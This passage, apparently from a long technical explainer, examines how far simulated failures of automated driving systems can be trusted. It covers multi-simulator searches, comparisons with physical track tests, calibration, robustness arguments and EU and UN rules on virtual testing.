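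On average, 70 per cent of the failures found by MultiSim were valid, compared with 65 per cent for digital siblings and 47 per cent for single simulators. Part of the advantage over single simulators follows from the method, because MultiSim reports only failures that have already occurred in two of the three simulators, while a single-simulator search needs only one. The comparison with digital siblings is more informative, because they too report only failures that occurred in two simulators.

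Single-simulator searches usually found more failures in total, so they could still find many valid ones. For Dave-2, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best MultiSim pair. A team could therefore search in one simulator and rerun the failures in others, but it would have more invalid failures to remove.

The share of valid failures also varied widely between the driving networks, which the averages don't show. When MultiSim paired BeamNG with Donkey, the small car's simulator, 99 per cent of the failures it found were valid for Dave-2, 98 per cent for ViT and 25 per cent for TCP. Pairing BeamNG with Udacity instead raised the share to 80 per cent for TCP but lowered it to 55 per cent for Dave-2. The researchers suggest that a pair with different vehicle physics exposes faults in control, while a pair with different image rendering exposes faults in perception.

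But changing the pair also changes the simulator used to check the failures. Udacity is used to check failures found in BeamNG and Donkey, and the researchers observed that cars in Udacity could not steer as sharply as in the other two. A simulator in which cars leave the lane easily will reproduce most failures, whatever their cause. The researchers acknowledge that this may explain why Udacity looked more reliable as a check than as part of a search. Testing cars in Udacity on some roads where they did not fail in BeamNG or Donkey would show how often Udacity produces a failure anyway.

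Some disagreements had a visible pattern. In BeamNG, Dave-2 sometimes moved into the left lane when a road segment shorter than 15 m led into a left turn, but in one such case it stayed in its lane in Donkey. The researchers trained a classifier to predict disagreements from the shape of the road. The disagreements it predicted for Dave-2 lay mostly between the group of roads where the network failed and the group where it passed.

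Verdicts change most easily when the margin is near zero, so kappa will be lower in a sample with many borderline scenarios than in one with mostly clear passes and failures, even if the simulators are the same.

Another version of MultiSim skipped roads when the classifier estimated the probability of a disagreement at above 70 per cent. With BeamNG and Donkey, this raised the share of valid failures for TCP from 26 to 44 per cent. For Dave-2, the share fell from 98.5 to 92.9 per cent, although the average number of valid failures rose slightly, from 23 to 25. Skipping roads is a disadvantage when the aim is to find as many faults as possible, because the skipped roads may include real failures that only one of the simulators can reproduce.

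### Predicting when a cheaper simulator is enough

SimFusion also predicts agreement, but uses the prediction to save computing time. It first learns from scenarios that have run in both the low-fidelity and high-fidelity simulators. During the search, it estimates the probability that the two would give the same verdict on each new scenario. If the estimate is above 0.8, SimFusion runs the scenario at low fidelity, and otherwise at high fidelity.

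Sorokin and colleagues repeated each search six times and counted only failures that also occurred in the high-fidelity simulator. The table gives the average number found per search. All searches for a given test had the same time budget, between 2.5 and 6 hours, not including the time to confirm failures afterwards.

| Test | Low fidelity only | High fidelity only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
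| Autoware, emergency braking | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Autoware, another car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| FrenetiX, highway | 6 | 16 | 44 |

The poor results at low fidelity are consistent with the near-zero kappa values. In the cut-in test, the low-fidelity search tried at least 600 scenarios each time and found no confirmed failures.

SimFusion also found more kinds of failure. The researchers grouped the emergency-braking failures found by all methods into clusters, and report that SimFusion covered 94 per cent of the clusters, compared with 60 per cent for high-fidelity simulation alone. However, SimFusion's failures were less evenly spread across the clusters.

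Sorokin and colleagues attribute the gains to learning where the high-fidelity simulator is useful, not just to having two simulators. Their control experiment only partly supports this. SimFusion found 17 per cent more failures for Autoware and 22 per cent more for FrenetiX than an otherwise identical version that selected the simulator at random for each scenario. This implies that random selection found about 36 failures per search for FrenetiX, still more than twice as many as the high-fidelity simulator alone. Most of the improvement for FrenetiX therefore came from mixing the simulators, perhaps because runs that need less computation let the search try more scenarios.

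The best classifiers had F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.86 for the two Autoware tests and 0.75 for FrenetiX. These scores appear to measure how well the classifiers identify agreement, the more common outcome. If so, a rule that always predicted agreement would score about 0.88 for Autoware and 0.77 for FrenetiX, given the overall rates of agreement. The FrenetiX classifier is still somewhat informative, since 74 per cent of its predictions of agreement were correct, compared with 62 per cent for the simple rule. For emergency braking, the figure was 79 per cent, almost the same as the overall rate of agreement for Autoware.

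The final check at high fidelity removes spurious failures, but SimFusion doesn't rerun scenarios that passed at low fidelity, so an incorrect prediction of agreement can cause it to miss a real failure.

To find out how often this happens, the researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed at low fidelity and ran them at high fidelity. Missed failures made up 20 per cent of the sample in the emergency-braking test and 16 per cent for FrenetiX. They do not report the sample sizes, so the precision of these figures is unknown. SimFusion ran about 1,000 scenarios at low fidelity over the six emergency-braking searches. If nearly all of them passed, a 20 per cent rate would mean about 200 missed failures, compared with the 1,481 it found.

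A team using this method can reserve some of its budget for such reruns. If 59 randomly chosen low-fidelity passes all pass again at high fidelity, the team can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all low-fidelity passes are missed failures. In the emergency-braking test, a high-fidelity run took about 30 seconds, so this check would take about half an hour.

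## Comparing simulated failures with physical tests

A failure can occur at every simulator setting a team tries and still not occur in reality, because changing the settings does not correct an error that all the runs share. If the obstacle is misplaced by 2 m, as in the earlier example of a translation error, varying the friction coefficient from 0.55 to 0.65 would not reveal the mistake, because the simulated car collides at every value even though the real car would stop in time.

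### Error rates against a physical reference

When a team runs the same scenarios in a simulator and physically, there are four possible outcomes. Let a be the number of scenarios that fail in both, b the number that fail only in the simulator, c the number that fail only physically and d the number that pass in both. Then

spurious failure rate = b / (a + b)

missed failure rate = c / (a + c)

The spurious failure rate is the share of simulated failures that do not occur physically. The missed failure rate is the share of physical failures that do not occur in simulation. Some researchers instead divide missed failures (c) by all simulated passes (c + d), as Sorokin's team did when they reran low-fidelity passes. When failures are rare, this gives a very different number. If 1 of 1,000 simulated passes fails physically and one other physical failure also occurs in simulation, this share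 is 0.1 per cent, but the missed failure rate is 50 per cent.

In their 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues ask researchers to publish all four counts and to separate routine scenarios from those near the boundary between passing and failing. Of the 235 studies in the survey, 107 compare sensor data or perception, but only 8 report how often runs passed or failed or how often the automation disengaged. Sensor comparisons are a poor substitute because more realistic images may not change a car's behaviour.

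Physical tests also take a lot of labor and time, so few are run. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a full-size car with a pedestrian dummy on a track in California. About eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for around 25 runs.

The tests also have to be mild. Speeds at the site had to stay under 30 mph, and the dummy walked at 1 m/s. The researchers left out some simulated failures because they required the dummy to start late, which was hard to do with the track equipment.

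Physical runs also vary. In one test case, the smallest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five runs. Part of this variation may have arisen because an operator started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown. One passed physical test is therefore weak evidence that a simulated failure is spurious.

### Three driving studies

Two other studies compared simulation with small electric cars on indoor tracks. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) disturbed the camera images of cars that had to stay on the road. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) placed obstacles on the road. The digital siblings study by Biagiola and colleagues does not belong in this comparison because its reference was a simulated copy of a small car.

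The error rates in the table follow from the published counts.

| Study | Simulated failures absent physically | Physical failures absent in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | 3 of 8 | 1 of 6 |
| Stocco and colleagues, corrupted images | 12–59 of 197 | 21–68 of 206 |
| Stocco and colleagues, adversarial images | 10 of 32 | 0 of 22 |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) | 5 of 5 | 7 of 7 |

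All three studies kept the simulator's settings fixed.

### A full-size car on a track

Fremont's team used a scenario in which the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. A run counts as unsafe if the car's centre comes within 2.5 m of the pedestrian's centre. The researchers simulated 1,294 versions, of which about 2 per cent were unsafe. They then tested seven of the simulated versions on a track, in 23 runs total. In simulation, two of the seven had been unsafe, three marginally safe and two clearly safe.

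Five of the eight track runs of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and one of them ended in a collision. Of the 15 track runs of the cases that were safe in simulation, one was unsafe. If the runs are independent, Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.009, so the simulation did help to select dangerous tests. The spurious failure rate is much less certain. It was 3 in 8, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 76 per cent, and the eight runs came from only two cases. Both cases failed at least once on the track, so counting cases instead of runs would give no spurious failures.

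The missed failure rate of 1 in 6 depends heavily on which cases were chosen for the track. Simulated failures made up 2 per cent of all versions but 35 per cent of the track runs. On the track, 5 in 8 simulated failures were unsafe, as was 1 in 15 of the other versions tested. If those rates applied to all 1,294 versions, 1.3 per cent of versions would be unsafe both on the track and in simulation, and 6.5 per cent would be unsafe on the track but safe in simulation. The missed failure rate would then be 84 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because ten of the 15 runs tested marginal cases, chosen for being close to simulated failures.

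Two tests can reach the same verdict through different failures. One case was unsafe in two of its four track runs. In the run that ended in a collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second. The researchers attribute the other unsafe run to the planning software, which switched between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking in most of the unsafe runs.

Fremont and colleagues recovered the dummy's actual timing from four track runs and simulated each run five more times with that timing, to separate inaccurate simulation from inaccurate execution on the track. They used the Skorokhod distance to compare the car's trajectories. It measures the worst mismatch between two runs in place or time, with a mismatch of 1 m or 1 s giving a distance of 1. The average distance was between 5.1 and 10.9 between track and simulation, and between 1.1 and 3.7 between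 repeated simulations, so variation between simulations explains only part of the gap. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly.

### Disturbed images on a small car

Stocco's team trained three neural networks to steer a 1:16-scale car around an 11 m track. Each network drove one lap in the simulator and one on the real track under each of 107 image disturbances. Ninety-five were ordinary corruptions such as blur, fog or low resolution. The other 12 were adversarial, meaning an algorithm had calculated small image changes that would steer the car the wrong way. A run failed if the car left the road, even if it later returned.

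The ordinary corruptions caused similar numbers of failures in simulation (197 in 285 laps) and on the physical track (206 in 285 laps). But the physical car left the track without recovering in 191 laps, compared with 152 in simulation. Simulation underestimated failures for some corruptions and overestimated them for others. Changes in brightness, contrast or colour saturation caused 27 failures in simulation and 38 on the physical track, while reduced resolution caused 15 in simulation and 10 on the physical track.

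The ranges in the table come from the totals for each network and class of corruption. For example, blurred images made one network fail 10 of 25 simulated laps and 18 of 25 physical ones. Only seven physical laps passed, so at most seven of the ten simulated failures can be spurious. Adding up these limits across all networks and classes gives a spurious failure rate between 6 and 30 per cent and a missed failure rate between 10 and 33 per cent.

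For the adversarial images, the totals are enough to calculate the error rates exactly. One network, Chauffeur, failed 8 of its 12 simulated laps and none of its physical ones, so all 8 simulated failures were spurious. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images weakens adversarial attacks.

Another explanation is that the networks differed as well as the environments. The researchers trained a separate copy of each network for each environment and calculated the adversarial changes from that copy's own training images. They also ran each condition only once per environment, so some of the disagreements may be random variation. The physical verdicts contain errors too, because another neural network estimated the real car's position from its camera images, with an average error of 2.3 cm on a track 52 cm wide.

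### Replacing simulated parts with real ones

The 2025 study tested the same two driving systems in every environment. One steered directly from camera images, using a network trained on real images from one room. The other was modular, detecting obstacles with lidar and planning a path around them. Both drove an easy and a harder course in the training room and a third course in a room that was not in the training images.

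Besides pure simulation and fully physical tests, the researchers ran two kinds of test that combined them. In one, the real car moved around the track while the software received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. The table shows the number of failed runs in the three conditions that had failures.

| System and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Fully physical |
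|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera-based, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

None of the simulated failures matched a physical one. Tests that mixed real and simulated parts help explain why. On the harder course, the camera-based system still failed when a real car supplied the motion, but stopped failing once it received real images. The spurious failures therefore came from the simulated images, which differed from the network's training images.

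The modular system's failures also came from sensing. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the system passed all eight runs both in simulation and in physical tests. The simulated lidar was apparently too good to reproduce the late detections that caused the physical failures.

These explanations rest on few runs. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.008 for the difference between simulation and reality in the first row, but 0.08 and 0.10 in the other two. Mixed reality had the same number of failures as the physical tests in all six conditions, which is encouraging, but 4 failures in 8 runs are compatible with any true failure rate from 16 to 84 per cent.

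### Fitting the settings to measurements

Calibration means choosing simulator settings so that the simulator's outputs match physical measurements. A common method minimises the sum of the squared differences:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ(θ))²

Here yᵢ is a measurement, such as a stopping distance, and ŷᵢ(θ) is the simulator's prediction of it at settings θ.

Several combinations of settings can fit the same measurements equally well, a problem known as non-identifiability. For example, if engineers measure a stopping distance of 26.6 m from 15 m/s, a delay of 0.45 s with a friction coefficient of 0.577 reproduces it. A delay of 0.55 s with a coefficient of 0.625 does too, because the better grip offsets the longer delay.

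The two combinations give different stopping distances at other speeds. From 25 m/s, the distances are 66.4 m and 64.8 m, so the simulated car hits an obstacle 65.5 m away under the first combination but stops in time under the second.

A measurement at a second speed can distinguish between the combinations of settings that fit the first, but only if the two speeds are far enough apart. At 14 m/s, the predictions differ by only 9 cm, which ordinary measurement error could hide. If several combinations still fit the data, the team can keep them all and replay the failure with each one.

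Measurements from ordinary driving may provide no information about a simulator setting that matters near failure. If a car never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² while engineers collect data, a friction coefficient of 0.3 fits as well as one of 0.9. In an emergency stop from 15 m/s, these values give braking distances of 38 and 13 m. One developer surveyed for *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (Afzal, Katz and colleagues, 2020) described a similar limitation. His simulator had no tyre model, so its cornering, acceleration and braking were unrealistic at higher speeds. Of the 28 surveyed developers who had decided against simulation for some project, 15 gave a lack of realism or accuracy as a reason.

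The simulated car in the 2025 study may also have been calibrated on too narrow a set of data. Given the same commands as the real car, its turning radius was 14 per cent too small on right turns and 45 per cent too small on left turns. The researchers suspect that the simulator was calibrated on right turns.

### Tuning a simulated handover

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) calibrated a simulator against observed failure rates. They studied a robot that picks up an object and offers it to a person. The robot lets go once its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling.

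In the first 100 simulated handovers, the robot dropped the object 20 times. The real robot then grasped and carried the object 100 times and dropped it only three times. Next, ten volunteers each took part in ten handovers with the real robot. The researchers used the failure rates from these experiments to tune the simulator and ran it 500 more times.

| Outcome | Simulation before tuning | Simulation after tuning | Experiments with volunteers |
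|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drops the object | 20.0% | 1.6% (8 of 499) | 2.0% (2 of 100) |
| Sensor misses the person's pull | 0% | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| Sensor misses the person's hand | 0% | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Successful handover | 80.0% | 87.8% | 88.0% |

Before tuning, the simulated success rate was only 8 percentage points below the physical rate because two larger errors partly offset each other. The simulated robot dropped the object far too often, but it never had the sensing errors that caused 10 of the 12 physical failures.

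To reduce the dropping, the researchers replaced default values for the object's mass distribution, the materials and the robot's joint limits with more realistic estimates. They changed these together, so the results do not show which value had caused the spurious failures. To reproduce the missed pulls, they lowered the simulated person's weakest pull from 5 N to 1 N by trial and error, because their recordings did not show how hard the volunteers had pulled. A less sensitive simulated sensor might have produced the same failure rate, but it would lead to different predictions about a person who always pulls firmly.

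The close agreement after tuning is partly circular, since the same experiments provided the data for both the tuning and the comparison. A fairer check would have used new volunteers.

The physical tests give only an imprecise estimate of the failure rate. For 2 failures in 100 handovers, the 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson confidence interval is 0.2 to 7.0 per cent. The tests therefore rule out a rate of 20 per cent, but they could not show whether a simulator that drops the object in 0.5 per cent of handovers is more accurate than one that drops it in 6 per cent. Estimating a rate of 2 per cent to within one percentage point would take about 750 physical handovers. These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which may not be true, because one volunteer accounted for four of the 12 failures.

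The tuned simulator matched these rates but was still inaccurate in other respects. One safety requirement limits the speed of the robot's hand within 10 cm of the person. The robot came that close in 90 of the physical handovers but in none of the 500 simulated ones, so the tuned simulator could not test this requirement.

In one of the 500 simulation runs, the control program crashed because its motion planner did not respond in time. This crash did not occur in the 100 physical handovers, but 100 tests are too few to rule out such a rare failure. Webster and colleagues could not determine whether it would happen on the real robot.

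Simulated runs can make a small number of physical ones more informative if the same scenarios run in both. The 2026 survey describes a method called Sim2Val, which uses such pairs as control variates. The idea is to correct the physical estimate for a sample of scenarios that happened to be unusually easy or hard in simulation:

P̂ = P̄_physical − c (P̄_sim, paired − P̄_sim, all)

The first average is the failure rate in the physical runs. The other two are the simulated failure rates in the paired scenarios and in a much larger sample from the same distribution, and c is a constant chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the simulated and physical outcomes have a correlation of r, the variance is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.9, each physical run is as informative as about five runs without the simulator, but with a correlation of 0.3, it is only as informative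 as 1.1. An inaccurate simulator therefore barely reduces the number of physical runs needed, though it does not bias the estimate if c is fixed in advance.

### Stable and fragile failures

None of these four studies tested whether failures that persist across simulator settings are more likely to occur in physical tests than failures that disappear after a small change in settings. Webster's team changed settings, but only to match the observed rates. Fremont's team came closest by suggesting that tests whose results vary little between simulated runs are more likely to reproduce on the track. They did not test this, and variation between identical runs is not the same as sensitivity to settings.

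A direct test would be to replay each simulated failure at several settings, label it stable or fragile, and then run it physically. If 70 per cent of stable failures and 40 per cent of fragile ones recurred, the researchers would need about 42 of each type for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At the pace of Fremont's team, running each failure once would take less than two days after set-up, provided all the scenarios could use the same equipment. Running each five times would take eight or nine days.

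The two groups would also need similar safety margins, since narrow failures are the least likely to recur in any reference. Otherwise, the researchers could not tell whether replaying failures at other settings had given them any information beyond the original margin.

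## What one simulator's verdict can support

Most simulated runs are never repeated in physical tests, so a team has to decide what it can conclude from the simulator alone. If a run fails, the team may want to conclude that the system can fail in operation, which a single genuine case is enough to establish. If a search finds no failures, the team may want to conclude that the system is safe enough, which is a claim about every situation the system is likely to meet.

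### From a simulated failure to a real one

The argument from a failure has three premises:

- The run violated the safety requirement inside the simulator (the verdict premise).
- In the respects that led to the failure, the simulator is close enough to reality that the real system would fail too (the accuracy premise).
- The scenario and the disturbances can occur in operation (the possibility premise).

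The verdict premise is usually the easiest to check, but it can be false. In one of the flakiness studies, CARLA reported anywhere from zero to five collisions for the same crash. A test that fails in only some runs barely weakens the argument, because hitting a pedestrian in three runs out of ten is enough to show that the car can hit one. A failure that depends on the test computer weakens it more. For example, a camera image might arrive late because the computer's processor was busy, when the real car's hardware would have delivered it on time.

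A failure that disappears when replayed at a new setting weakens the accuracy premise, and how much depends on how precisely the team knows the real value of that setting. The braking car collides at a friction of 0.58 but not at 0.59, so a team that knows the real friction only to within 0.05 can't tell whether that collision would have happened in reality. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that run, since a slightly faster car still collides at 0.59. A team should therefore search for similar failures at the new setting before dismissing the original one.

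A simulated failure can be fragile without being wrong. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) makes comparing sensitivities part of validation, so if the real system responds strongly to a small change in some variable, the simulation should too. For example, a car braking at the limit of its grip is sensitive to friction. A narrow collision that persisted through every change in simulated friction would therefore be a reason to distrust the simulator.

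Settings that control the disturbances affect the possibility premise instead. Lowering the noise level does not change a replayed collision, but it can make the sequence of sensor errors that caused the collision too rare to matter.

### Fragile failures and debugging

A simulated trace can reveal a software fault even if the crash it shows depends on the simulator's settings. Suppose a trace shows that a driving program treats a missing lidar message as an empty road and accelerates. An engineer can confirm the fault by reading the code, or by withholding the message from the program in a separate test. Neither check depends on whether the simulated car hits a pedestrian at a friction of 0.58 or 0.59.

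This is one reason crude simulators remain popular. Afzal and colleagues cite studies in which low-fidelity simulation found many bugs with few resources. One developer in their survey wanted a simulator with adjustable physics, to try out ideas at low fidelity and validate them at higher fidelity.

The main risk is that a repair made in response to a simulated failure makes the real system less safe. If a simulator underestimates friction, an engineer may make the car brake earlier and more often to prevent a collision that would not happen in reality. The real car may then be hit from behind more often. A repair that corrects an identified fault in the code is safer than one that adjusts a parameter until the simulated failure goes away.

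### From a search without failures to a safe system

The argument from a clean search starts from the fact that the search found no failure at the nominal settings θ0. It then needs four more premises:

- The search would probably have found a failure at θ0 if failures were more common than some limit (the search premise).
- The scenarios and the disturbance model cover the conditions in which the system will operate (the coverage premise).
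- The failure probability stays below the limit at every plausible combination of settings, and one of these combinations represents reality well enough (the settings premise).
- A failure probability at the limit is acceptable (the tolerance premise).

The strength of the search premise depends on the search method. If 3 million runs with disturbances drawn at random from the model p(w) all pass, the failure probability at θ0 is below one in a million with 95 per cent confidence. A guided search that finds no failures in 3 million runs does not give this bound, because its disturbances are not drawn from p(w) and its runs may all have been in a region without failures. The bound from random runs applies only to θ0, and more runs at θ0 can't extend it to other settings.

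The table shows how each kind of sensitivity affects the two arguments.

| What changes | "The system can fail" | "The system is safe enough" |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict of an unchanged test | Little effect if the failure recurs in some runs | Weakens the search premise, because one pass per scenario may be luck |
| The verdict of a recorded failure at another setting | Weakens the accuracy premise for that trajectory | Weakens the settings premise, because passes may change too |
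| The failures that a repeated search finds | Little effect on failures already found | Weakens the search premise, because each search misses some types |
| The failure probability | Little effect while it stays above zero | Weakens the settings premise if the probability may exceed the limit |

Sensitivity to simulator settings weakens a claim that a system is safe more than a claim that it can fail. If half of the recorded failures do not recur on replay, the rest still show that the system can fail. But the claim of safety no longer follows if a single plausible setting raises the failure probability above the limit.

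### The case for trusting persistent failures

Many engineers treat a failure as more credible if it persists when they change the settings or the simulator. An argument for this practice comes from the biologist Richard Levins. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he recommended studying a problem with several models that share a central biological assumption but make different simplifications. If the models all give the same result, it probably does not depend on any one simplification.

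The philosopher Michael Weisberg described the procedure more exactly in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). The researcher finds a result that many models share, identifies the structure common to those models, and states that if this structure is present and nothing interferes, the result will follow. Finally, the researcher looks for conditions under which this statement fails. One of Weisberg's examples is a pesticide that kills both a pest and its predator. In a family of population models, the pest then makes up a larger share of the survivors, because in all of them the predators depend on the pest for food.

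Simulated failures fit this scheme well. The common structure is the system under test and the scenario layout, while friction, time step and sensor model vary. If the car collides in every variation, the collision probably does not depend on an exact friction value. Simulation has an advantage over population biology here, because the common structure can include the actual driving software instead of a model of it.

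### The objection from shared assumptions

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised Levins's reasoning in 1993. If a researcher knows that at least one of the models is true, a result that follows from all of them must be true. But if every model may be false, their agreement alone doesn't show that the result is true, because it may come from a false assumption they share.

Every simulator is wrong in some respect, so the objection applies here. For example, the collision with the obstacle persisted at every friction value because the obstacle was misplaced in every run.

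Levins replied the same year that robustness separates conclusions that depend on the models' common core from those that depend on their simplifications. Weisberg's conditional is a more modest version of this answer. Agreement between models supports the claim that the core produces the result, but separate evidence must show that the core exists in the real world.

If a failure persists at every plausible friction value, the test team does not need to measure friction more precisely. But a failure is not necessarily real because many runs show it, so the team still has to check what all the runs had in common, such as the obstacle's position, the sensor model and the software that computes the verdict.

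### What a second simulator adds

A small Bayesian calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose half of the failures that a search finds in simulator A are real. Simulator B reproduces a real failure with probability r = 0.9 and a spurious one with probability s. If π is the probability that the failure is real before the second test, then after B also shows the failure it is

P(real | B fails) = πr / (πr + (1 − π)s)

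If the errors of the two simulators are unrelated and s is 0.1, the probability rises from 50 to 90 per cent. If instead 40 per cent of A's spurious failures come from a lidar model that B also uses, and B always reproduces them, then s = 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.1 = 0.46 and the probability rises only to 66 per cent. The table adds a third simulator, C, with the same reproduction rates. In the last column, C also uses the same lidar model.

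| Results | Probability that the failure is real, unrelated errors | Same, with 40% shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Failure in A | 50% | 50% |
| Failure in A and B | 90% | 66% |
| Failure in A, B and C | 99% | 67% |
| Failure in A, pass in B | 10% | 16% |

When the simulators share errors, the third adds almost nothing, because most of the spurious failures that B reproduces come from the shared lidar model, and C reproduces them too. If C had its own lidar model and its errors were unrelated to those of A and B, agreement among all three would raise the probability that a failure is real to 95 per cent. A team adding one more simulator should therefore choose one that differs in the component the team trusts least.

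The inputs to this calculation are invented, and teams rarely know what share of errors two simulations have in common. That share is likely to be high when a team changes only one setting within a single simulator, because everything else stays the same. If a failure still occurs after such a change, that is only weak evidence that the failure is real, though it is stronger evidence that the setting didn't cause it.

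### Failures that only one simulator shows

The MultiSim search gives lower priority to failures that occur in only one of its two simulators. Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure seen in all three of their simulators indicates a true defect, "as it is independent of any single simulator". Such a failure could still depend on something the three share, such as the description of the road that each one receives.

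They rely on agreement because they use the simulators as finished products, and developers usually cannot find or repair faults inside them. If a team can't tell why two simulators disagree, it can at least avoid investigating many spurious failures by setting the disputed ones aside. This seems reasonable for early testing, when there are more failures than anyone has time to fix.

Requiring simulators to agree can discard real failures, because the simulator with the unusual result may be the accurate one. Suppose B in the calculation above uses an idealised lidar and reproduces only 30 per cent of real failures instead of 90, while still reproducing 10 per cent of spurious ones. If the team discards every failure that B does not reproduce, it loses 70 per cent of the real failures, and 44 per cent of what it discards is real. In the small-car example, the simulated lidar was too good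 to reproduce the late detections seen on the physical track. A second simulator with realistic lidar noise might have shown those failures, but a rule requiring agreement would have removed them.

The definition of a simulator-agnostic failure partly addresses this problem by requiring the other simulator to have "equivalent capabilities". Whether two simulators meet that condition depends on the failure. Sorokin and colleagues give an example in which a car leaves its lane on a 70 m road with three curves in Donkey and BeamNG but not in Udacity. If the cause is how sharply the simulated cars can steer, a majority vote does not show which of the three steers most like the real car.

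A better procedure is to find when the two runs first diverge, identify the component responsible, and compare that component with measurements. If this takes too long, the team can record the failure as unresolved. This record matters most when the team cites a clean search as evidence of safety, because a search that found no failures shared by two simulators may still have found several in one.

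### Turning sensitivity into a claim about risk

A claim of safety usually contains a number, and there are two main ways to include the settings in it. The worst case takes the highest failure probability over a set Θ of plausible settings. The average weights each setting by its plausibility q(θ), with weights that add up to 1:

P_worst = max over θ in Θ of P_fail(θ)

P_average = Σ q(θ) P_fail(θ)

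Suppose the failure probability is 1 in a million under settings that carry 99 per cent of the weight, including the nominal ones, and 1 in 1,000 under the rest. The average is

0.99 · 0.000001 + 0.01 · 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the nominal figure. The worst case is 1,000 times the nominal figure. If the limit were 1 in 100,000, the system would meet it at the nominal settings and miss it by either of the other measures.

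About 91 per cent of the average comes from the unfavourable settings, which have 1 per cent of the weight, so the result depends heavily on a weight that engineers may have to guess. The average is 2 in a million if that weight is 0.1 per cent and 51 in a million if it is 5 per cent. Two experts who both consider these settings unlikely could therefore disagree about the risk by a factor of 25.

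Testing settings in proportion to their plausibility weights would probably miss the problem. In 3,000 such runs, the chance of seeing any failure is about 3 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if every run uses the unfavourable settings. A team that suspects a group of settings should test it separately and apply the weights to the results afterwards.

The average also has two possible meanings. Suppose the scenario occurs 10,000 times in operation. If the uncertain quantity varies independently between occurrences, as road friction might, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 per cent. If it is a fixed property of the vehicle that nobody has measured, such as a delay in the brakes, the chance is about 2 per cent, but in half of the cases with a failure, the vehicle has the unfavourable value and will fail about ten times. The expected number of failures is 0.11 either way. In the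 second case, measuring the delay before the vehicle enters service would show which value it has, which extra simulator runs cannot do.

Using the worst case over a set of simulator settings removes the need to weight them, but a team must still choose where the set ends. With a delay of 0.5 s, the braking car's lowest margin is +0.06 m for friction values from 0.59 to 0.61 and −1.35 m for values from 0.55 to 0.65. If the set includes sheet ice, almost every car fails. The team therefore has to justify the boundary, ideally with measurements, before it knows which choice gives a pass.

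Finding the worst case is also difficult. Testing every combination of the two extremes of 16 settings would take 65,536 runs, or about 592 days at 13 minutes per run, and the worst combination may not lie at the extremes. The worst result a team has found therefore shows only that the true worst case is at least that bad.

The average failure probability across simulator settings suits a comparison with a numerical risk target if the team can defend the weights it gives those settings. If it can't, reporting the worst case over a justified set of settings is more honest. In either case, the team should also report the failure probability under the unfavourable settings so that readers can apply their own weights.

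### Rules for automated vehicles in the European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles that carry passengers or goods in predefined areas or on predefined routes, and of automated valet parking. Part 4 of its Annex III sets out how a manufacturer shows that its simulation tools are credible enough to serve as evidence.

The manufacturer must carry out a sensitivity analysis and document that it has identified the parameters that most influence the simulation output, for example by perturbing the model's parameters. It must also show that it calibrated these parameters with robust procedures. It must estimate numerical errors, including those caused by the time step, and keep them small enough not to affect validation. For models with random elements, it must characterise the variance and make it possible to repeat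 runs deterministically.

Part 4 then requires an uncertainty analysis. The manufacturer must describe the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, and propagate it through the simulation to the results. Depending on the outcome, it has to add safety margins when it uses virtual tests. It must also aim to separate variation that it can only estimate, such as the varying friction above, from uncertainty that better knowledge would reduce, such as the unmeasured delay. Comparing modelling approaches appears only as an example of how to quantify structural uncertainty, so Part 4 does not require a second simulator.

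The text lets the manufacturer choose the output for the sensitivity analysis. This is a weakness, because a manufacturer that analysed only the variation in the safety margin could overlook a setting that causes rare failures. Part 4 also does not require replaying recorded failures at other settings or repeating a search, and it sets no numerical limit on sensitivity.

The approval authority must assess the manufacturer's documentation and may carry out physical tests of the simulation tool. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, mainly by adding requirements for valet parking, but left Part 4 unchanged.

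### The United Nations rules

On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to its 1958 vehicle agreement of a draft regulation on automated driving systems, provisionally No. 185. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. According to UN News (2026), the new rules require manufacturers to ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria.

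According to a session report on the GlobalAutoRegs page *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the draft relies more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a documented argument that the system is safe enough, so the manufacturer has to defend the premises about search and settings in writing.

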